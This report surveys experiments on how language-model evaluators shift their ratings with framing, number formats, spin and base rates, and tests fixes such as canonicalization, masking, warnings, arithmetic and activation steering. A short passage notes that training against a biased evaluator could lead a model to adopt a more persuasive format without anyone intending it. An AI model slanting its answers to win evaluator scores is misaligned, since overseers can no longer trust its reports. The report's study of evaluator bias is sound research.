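The two judgments aren't quite equivalent, however. In the doctor-and-nurse experiment described earlier, both models assumed that nurses never perform surgery, which makes Person X wrong. Suppose that, before we know about the surgery, the odds of being a doctor are 2 for the man and 1/2 for the woman. If doctors are 50 times as likely as nurses to have performed surgery, the odds become 100 and 25, or probabilities of 99% and 96%, so Person X is right by three percentage points. If nurses never perform surgery, both probabilities are 100%.

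In a separate pilot study, both models answered in every run that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. A low accuracy rating is consistent with those answers. But an error of a few points doesn't explain why Claude gave the statement the lowest possible fairness rating every time.

The models' responses in another pilot study are harder to excuse. Person X stated that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had, and made similar statements about firefighters and construction workers. Plenty of people who aren't butchers carve pigs, so the base rate matters. People judged these statements less harshly than the one about doctors, but both models strongly condemned all three. A model evaluating a correct statistical argument might likewise mark it down if the conclusion sounds offensive, even if the model uses base rates well itself.

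### Checking numbers against evidence

Fact-checking tests number formats more directly, because researchers can rewrite a true claim in several ways without making it false. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) did this with real claims that fact-checkers had already verified, changing exact figures to approximate ones ("about 1,000 dollars" for 1,025) or to ranges ("between 20 and 30 percent" for 25 percent). The models had to decide whether each claim was true, given the evidence. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5.4 Pro (last row of the table).

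| Model | Accepted true claims, original wording | With "about" | With a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 83% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 72% | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 69% | 55% |
| o3 | 76% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 75% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78% | 77% | 82% |

The format strongly affected GPT-4o and Gemini without reasoning, but had little or no effect on o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Not every claim suited every format, so the columns cover slightly different sets of claims. Differences of a few points could be chance, but a drop of 39 points is too large for that. The models may have rejected some claims because they were vague, but a range that contains the true figure doesn't contradict the evidence.

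Reasoning models again do well when a question has an answer they can work out, such as whether 25 lies between 20 and 30. Good results on fact-checking may therefore not carry over to ratings like those in the spin study.

A fact-checker must also reject false numbers. When Aarnes and Setty altered true claims to make them false, GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 74% of them. This figure includes claims in which they replaced the number with a row of "#" symbols, which they counted as false. The model rejected only 17% of those, but it is debatable whether a claim with its number hidden is false. Excluding these and a small group of claims with an added minus sign, it rejected about 90%.

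High accuracy on ordinary claims is weak evidence that a model can check numbers. After training only on unaltered claims, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 96% of the true claims but rejected just 9% of the altered ones. It had apparently learned to confirm claims that looked like the evidence without comparing the numbers.

Also training the model on altered claims raised the rejection rate to 98%, but the improvement didn't extend to cases where the evidence changed and the claim stayed the same. The researchers tested these cases with pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a correction. The trained model judged both sentences in a pair correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 84% for the untrained model. It accepted "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million, because it had learned to check whether two numbers were close rather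 than whether one was larger.

### Writers who choose the format

People whose claims are being evaluated often have a reason to prefer one wording, while people asking for advice usually don't. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator passes a claim 60% of the time in one format and 40% of the time in another, and both versions are true. A writer who chooses the first format raises the claim's chance of passing by 20 percentage points.

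In the fact-checking test, a writer with a true claim would have gained 25 points with GPT-4o by giving the exact figure instead of a range, but only about 3 with GPT-5. Spin is less innocent because the writer chooses which true results to include. If two trials had equally disappointing results, the one with spin in its abstract would have scored 3.38 points higher on average on the models' ten-point scale.

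Besides choosing a format, a writer can change the overall impression while keeping each fact accurate. *JANUS* (2026) studies how language models slant true facts to suit an institution's goals. It counts sentences as favourable if they amplify a positive fact, soften a negative one or add reassuring language.

Developers use evaluators to score a model's answers during training. If the evaluator gives higher scores to answers that use relative risks than to those that use absolute risks, training will favour relative risks. The trained model could end up using the more persuasive format even if nobody intended it to or knew about the evaluator's bias. None of the experiments above tested this, but it follows from how such training works.

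A bias against ranges can put honest writers at a disadvantage by rewarding false precision. GPT-4o would have rejected a scientist's true claim more often if she gave a range because the exact figure was uncertain than if she gave a single number.

### Why more evaluators may not help

A common way to make evaluations more reliable is to average several of them. To see when this works, write evaluator $i$'s rating of a claim as

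$$s_i = v + b + d_i + e_i$$

where $v$ is the rating the claim deserves, $b$ is the shift that the format causes in all evaluators, $d_i$ is how far evaluator $i$'s own shift differs from the shared one, and $e_i$ is random variation between runs. The average of $m$ evaluators is

$$v + b + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(d_i + e_i)$$

If the $d_i$ and $e_i$ are independent and average to zero, the last term shrinks as $m$ grows, but the shared shift $b$ stays the same. In the spin study, all 22 models shifted in the same direction, so a panel that averaged their ratings would still have rated the treatments 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin.

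Majority voting can increase the effect of format, for example when each evaluator on a panel independently passes the same claim 60% of the time in one format and 40% of the time in the other.

| Evaluators on the panel | Majority passes the claim, format one | Majority passes the claim, format two | Writer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 47 points |
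| 25 | 85% | 15% | 69 points |

Voting removes the randomness that had partly hidden the bias. A writer who chooses the worse format still has a fair chance of passing with one evaluator, but with 25 evaluators the format usually decides the result. The larger panel also looks more reliable, because it more often gives the same verdict when someone repeats the test on the same text.

Agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right, because they may share a bias. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models, including o3-mini and Grok 2, assess 4,800 statements on political, social and health topics. The models agreed closely when they didn't know who had written a statement, but the agreement broke down when the prompt attributed it to another language model or to a person of a particular nationality.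 Averaging the models' assessments could cancel part of a bias that differs between them, as this one does, but not a bias they all share.

Averaging also works less well if the evaluators see one another's scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that an earlier score in the prompt makes an evaluator's judgment less independent. If evaluators score in sequence, the first one's error could spread to the rest.

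### Comparing claims in the same format

Comparisons suffer less from a format's shift if both claims use that format. If the deserved ratings are $v_1$ and $v_2$ and the shift is $b$ for both, then

$$(v_1 + b) - (v_2 + b) = v_1 - v_2$$

and the shift cancels out. An evaluator that rates every drug too highly when it reads relative risks could still rank the drugs correctly, while a fixed pass mark would let too many of them through.

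The cancellation is exact only if the format shifts both ratings equally. In Zhang and colleagues' study of everyday advice, loss wording raised risk ratings most when success was unlikely. Comparing an option with a 20% chance of success to one with an 80% chance, both in loss wording, would therefore exaggerate the difference in their risk ratings by 0.43 points. The order would still be right, since the option less likely to succeed is the riskier one.

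Wording two options differently could reverse a close ranking. If both had a 20% chance of success, but one description mentioned only success and the other only failure, the model would rate the second about half a point riskier.

The shared format also has to include the starting risks. Suppose one drug cuts heart attacks from 2 to 1 in every 10,000 patients, and another cuts them from 1,000 to 800. The relative reductions are 50% and 20%. Given only those percentages, even an unbiased evaluator might prefer the first drug, although the second prevents 200 times as many heart attacks.

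## What makes a model's judgment less dependent on presentation?

Giving a model its numbers in one fixed form has worked well in experiments, and so has having it do the arithmetic before it answers. Warning a model about bias has helped much less. Some methods reduced one bias but made another worse, and answers that vary less with wording aren't always better.

### Rewriting the probability

For probability canonicalization, Zhang and colleagues replaced the gain and loss wordings with a single sentence giving both probabilities. For example, if an investment had a 60% chance of paying off, the prompt gave a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome, whichever one the person had mentioned.

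The rewriting was tested on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 32 scenarios at four probabilities each. The share of pairs in which gain and loss wording led to different recommendations fell from 34.2% before the rewriting to 6.7% afterwards, and the average difference in risk ratings fell from 0.36 points to almost zero.

The method guaranteed most of this result. The rewriting makes the gain and loss prompts identical, so only random variation can make the answers differ, and two runs of the same prompt had already disagreed 7.1% of the time. The models are presumably as sensitive to wording as before, but they no longer receive different wordings, which is enough for someone who only wants consistent advice.

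Rewriting real messages would be harder than rewriting the test prompts, which had a set place for the probability sentence. A real person might write, "My cousin says four in ten of these places close within a year." Software would have to find the number, work out which outcome it describes and decide whether that outcome is good or bad. If it got this wrong, the model would receive a false probability stated as fact.

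The fixed sentence could also introduce a bias, because it always puts the good outcome first. Some models are sensitive to order, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the reverse order. If putting the good outcome first makes a model more likely to recommend the investment, canonicalization gives everyone the same slightly optimistic advice. A researcher could check this by running both orders and comparing how often the model answers "yes". Even with this bias, an evaluator would be harder to exploit, because a writer could no longer gain by choosing the wording.

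Canonicalization also can't supply missing facts, such as the starting risk behind a claim of "50% lower risk".

### Hiding suggestive words

Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, substituted meaningless labels for words that might mislead a model. In their main test, which resembles the Linda problem, the model is told that a woman with long hair and a colourful coat is reading in a café, and is asked whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. The answer is an artist, because every artist who likes to read is also an artist.

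GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 70B never gave that answer in 80 runs, although Gemini declined to choose in 19 of its 20 runs. The researchers then masked the description by replacing words with labels, such as "b321" for "artist". The models answered correctly in 13 of 40 runs when the prompt also explained the labels in neutral terms ("type of occupation"), and in 14 of 40 when it left out most of these explanations.

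The totals are similar, but GPT-4 and Gemini had opposite results. GPT-4 was right in all ten runs with the explanations and in one of ten without them, while Gemini was right in none with them and in all ten without them. Llama 2 was never right. A coin toss would have been right about 20 times in 40, so masking seems to have removed one reason for the wrong answer without getting the models to use the rule that gives the right one.

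The researchers also chose which words to mask partly by reading the models' wrong answers to the same problem. Someone working with a new text would have to guess which words to mask. Another of their tests asked models to find combinations of traits that occur together in a small table of animals. With the traits masked, Llama 3.1 405B found 230 of the 235 correct combinations instead of 194, but it also listed more combinations that weren't in the table.

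None of these tests involved gain-loss framing or base rates, and masking may suit those problems badly. If a prompt hides the words "survive" and "die", the model can't tell whether 95% is the survival rate or the death rate. Hiding the description of Jack in the lawyer-engineer problem would force a model to rely on the base rate, but it would also remove real evidence. Masking a drug's name is safer and might stop the drug's reputation from affecting the rating, but it doesn't eliminate the effect of spin. The cancer abstracts in the spin experiment already used labels such as "treatment A", and spin still raised the models' ratings by more than three points.

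### Telling the model to be careful

The easiest countermeasure is to add a warning to the prompt. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) gave one of OpenAI's GPT models ten medical cases, with and without the sentence "Please keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning." With the warning, the answers were 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often. But overall bias fell by only 6.9%, and no bias disappeared. A long answer that mentions the danger of bias may therefore look more trustworthy than it is.

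Zhang and colleagues gave the model a more specific instruction, which was to identify the probabilities of both outcomes before giving advice and to base the advice on them rather than on positive or negative wording. Recommendations then differed between gain and loss wording in 22.8% of pairs, down from 34.2%. If about 7 percentage points of each figure are random variation, the instruction removed roughly 40% of the effect of wording. This is a fairer test of the models than canonicalization, because the two prompts still differed. But complete reversals between "yes" and "no" rose from 6 to 18 of 1,152 pairs, though Zhang and colleagues don't consider this increase reliable.

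Another approach is to give the model a role. *Behavioral Economics of AI* tested this by telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility theory. Their answers became more rational on questions about both preferences and beliefs, but the paper calls the improvement "economically modest". Adding useful information to the role didn't make the approach effective. For the preference questions, the instruction also names the theory used to judge which answers were rational, so some of the improvement may come from telling the models how their answers would be scored.

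General advice to be objective can also backfire. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on problems with and without an element meant to bias the answer. They measured accuracy on judgment problems by how often a model gave the same answer in both cases. A prefix telling the models to think carefully and use only objective facts lowered this accuracy by 4.4 points on average across 30 biases. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing problems, though the models still changed their answers more than three quarters of the time. It fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later.

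Some of these losses may come from the prefix itself rather than from bias, because the prefix appeared only in the prompts with the biasing element. A cleaner test would add the prefix to both prompts. The paper's account of earlier research also needs checking against the originals, since its reference list gives Talboy and Fuller's paper the title of a different work.

### Asking about spin before asking for a rating

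A model that can recognise spin may still be swayed by it, so Yun and colleagues tried two ways of linking spin detection to treatment ratings. In the first, they told the model in the rating prompt whether the abstract contained spin, using either the correct label or the model's own earlier verdict. In the second, they used a single prompt to ask the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment in light of that decision.

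The table shows how many points higher the models rated a treatment's benefit when the abstract contained spin. For comparison, the experts' shift on the cancer abstracts was 0.71.

| Prompt | Cancer abstracts | Abstracts from other specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| With the model's own verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| With the correct verdict | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Verdict and rating in one prompt | 1.14 | Between 1.05 and 1.99 |

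Supplying the correct verdict helped on both sets, but someone must already have checked the abstract, which defeats much of the purpose of using a model. The models' own verdicts didn't help on the second set, perhaps because those verdicts were right only 60% of the time, little better than chance. The combined prompt is the most practical. On the cancer abstracts, it helped more than supplying the correct verdict, so a model may benefit more from working out the verdict than from being given it.

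Some cases differ from the averages. GPT-4o Mini originally rated one treatment 7 with spin and 3 without, a gap of four points. Given the correct verdicts, it answered 6 and 2, so the gap stayed the same. Given its own verdicts, it answered 7 and 2, which widened the gap to five. With the combined prompt, it answered 4 and 2, which narrowed the gap to two.

Another problem with the cancer results is that none of those trials had found a significant benefit on a main outcome, so an instruction that simply made models rate every treatment lower would have looked like an improvement. Before using the combined prompt in an evaluator, a developer should also test it on trials of treatments that clearly work. If those ratings fall too, the prompt is making models underrate effective treatments.

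### Asking for arithmetic or for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by averaging several of their own guesses. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether language models can too. The main comparison used two kinds of problem, both with correct answers. One required combining a base rate with new evidence. The other was a framing problem in which the prompt gave either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups of people, and the model had to estimate the overall chance of success.

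For example, suppose that 60% of people are in group A, where 55% succeed, and 40% are in group B, where 25% succeed. The overall chance of success is

$$0.6 \times 55\% + 0.4 \times 25\% = 43\%$$

In the other version, 45% of group A and 75% of group B fail, which is 57% overall, so the answer is still 43%.

Four models answered, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B. The table gives their average results in percentage points.

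| What the prompt asked for | Error on base-rate problems | Difference between frames |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.05 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic, then an answer | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 4.04 |

Asking the models for several estimates nearly removed the framing effect but made their answers to base-rate problems worse. When the models also had to state how likely each estimate was to be right, both results got worse. Asking for these likelihoods must have changed the estimates themselves, because taking a plain average of the same estimates, instead of weighting them by likelihood, changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

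Doing the arithmetic first was best on both measures, but the steps have to suit the problem. In an earlier exploratory test, Jhang gave models a template with a starting belief, a shift for the evidence and a final estimate. That fits a base-rate problem, but the framing problems need a weighted average. On those, the template raised the difference between frames from 13 to 33 points in GPT-4o-mini and from 7 to 18 in Gemma 4, although it lowered it from 22 to 11 in Nemotron 3.5. (These figures come from answers on unusual scales, such as 0 to 13.)

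Newer models have less room to improve. When Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on base-rate problems that stated every number, their direct answers were already close to correct. Asking Sonnet 5.5 for five weighted estimates instead of one increased its error by about a point.

These results apply to problems that arithmetic can solve, so they may not extend to advice such as whether to invest in a startup.

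### Changing the model's internal activity

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias without relying on the prompt. They recorded a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text, for prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and for matching prompts that discouraged it. They averaged each set and used the difference between the averages as a "direction" for that group of biases. They then subtracted a multiple of this direction from the activations while the model answered, a method called activation steering.

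At the settings the researchers judged best, steering with learned directions reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% in Llama and Qwen. But steering with random directions worked about as well. For judgment biases in Llama, the bias score fell by 0.121 with the learned direction and by 0.111 with random ones. None of the eight comparisons showed a significant difference. Steering may therefore have worked by disturbing the models in general, not by removing anything specific to bias.

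That disturbance can harm a model's other abilities. Steering against judgment biases lowered Qwen's results on 25 other benchmarks by an average of 19 points. Llama lost less than one point, but this was at a steering strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. The larger reductions in Llama needed strengths of 1.6 to 3. In an early check with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell to zero at strengths of 1 and above. Bias may therefore fall at those strengths only because the model gives fewer sensible answers.

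Steering also requires access to the activations, which companies don't normally provide for models such as Claude and GPT. Most people who use a model as an evaluator can change only the prompt and the steps around it.

### Checking one claim step by step

The more promising methods can be combined into a procedure for a model evaluator. None of these studies tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for its steps varies:

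| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Extract the numbers | Inference. The experiments supplied the numbers in a convenient form. |
| Calculate the risks with code | Partly tested. Jhang found that written arithmetic helped, and Filbry and colleagues found that code helped with harder probability problems. |
| Mark what is missing | Inference. Zhang and colleagues included this in their instruction but didn't test it separately. |
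| Ask about spin before asking for a verdict | Tested by Yun and colleagues, with mixed results. |
| Judge the claim in two formats | Inference. Researchers use this to measure bias, not to catch individual errors. |
| Send disagreements to a person | Inference. |

The real trial that GPT-4o Mini rated 7 or 3, depending on the abstract, compared an examination of the cervix with and without treatment A. An invented advertisement based on this trial could read, "Adding treatment A to the examination finds 26% more precancerous cells."

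A model can extract the figures from the source and record which group each describes. For example, among women whose earlier test had shown only mild abnormalities, the examination found precancerous cells in 14.4% with treatment A and 11.4% without it. Among all the women, the counts were 238 of 1,090 with treatment A and 218 of 1,096 without it. A simple program should then confirm that every extracted number appears in the source, because an error would affect every later step.

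**Calculate the risks.** The advertisement's 26% comes from the subgroup, since 14.4 is 26% more than 11.4. For all the women, the absolute difference is

$$\frac{238}{1090} - \frac{218}{1096} = 21.8\% - 19.9\% = 1.9 \text{ points}$$

That is a relative increase of 9.8%, or one extra detection for about every 51 women. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.218 \times 0.782}{1090} + \frac{0.199 \times 0.801}{1096}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

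so the 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 5.4 points and includes no difference at all. Recalculating the p-value is also worthwhile. The abstract without spin gives 0.143, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.29.

Before any model has had to judge anything, the code has shown that the advertised 26% doesn't match the 9.8% for all the women.

The prompt should list what the figures leave out and tell the model not to guess it. The figures don't include the number of women in the subgroup, so the code can't calculate an interval for the 26%. They show how often the examination found precancerous cells but not how many women had them (the base rate), so nobody can calculate what share of cases it missed. They also don't show how many healthy women had unnecessary follow-up tests.

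**The model now judges the claim in two formats.** It receives the claim and the calculated results in two separate conversations. One version describes detection as 9.8% higher with treatment A than the 19.9% found without it. The other gives the two rates, 21.8% with treatment A and 19.9% without it. Both include the interval, the subgroup result and the list of gaps. Each prompt first asks whether the claim overstates the trial's results, then whether the trial supports the claim. The answer options "yes", "no" and "can't tell" appear in random order.

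The right answer is "no", because the advertisement presents a subgroup result as if it applied to everyone. Since the two versions contain the same facts, a different verdict must come from the format or from chance. Running each version five times helps to tell format from chance, though five runs can reveal only a large effect.

A reasonable rule is to involve a person if the two versions' most common verdicts differ, or if the five runs of either version are badly split. How much work this creates depends on the claims. In Zhang and colleagues' study of advice on high-stakes decisions, comparing one run of each wording would have sent about a third of the questions to a person. Claims with complete numbers and a narrow question should cause fewer disagreements, but that is an untested guess.

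A model can give the same wrong verdict in both formats. For example, a model that treats p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as completely different will probably do so in both. To catch errors like this, the person running the evaluator can mix in claims whose correct verdicts are known. These should include true claims as well as false ones, because an evaluator that rejects everything is perfectly consistent and would be right about every false claim.

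A relative figure alone swayed most doctors in the Geneva survey, so the reviewer needs the same protection as the model. They should see both risks, the interval and the list of gaps before seeing the advertisement's 26%.
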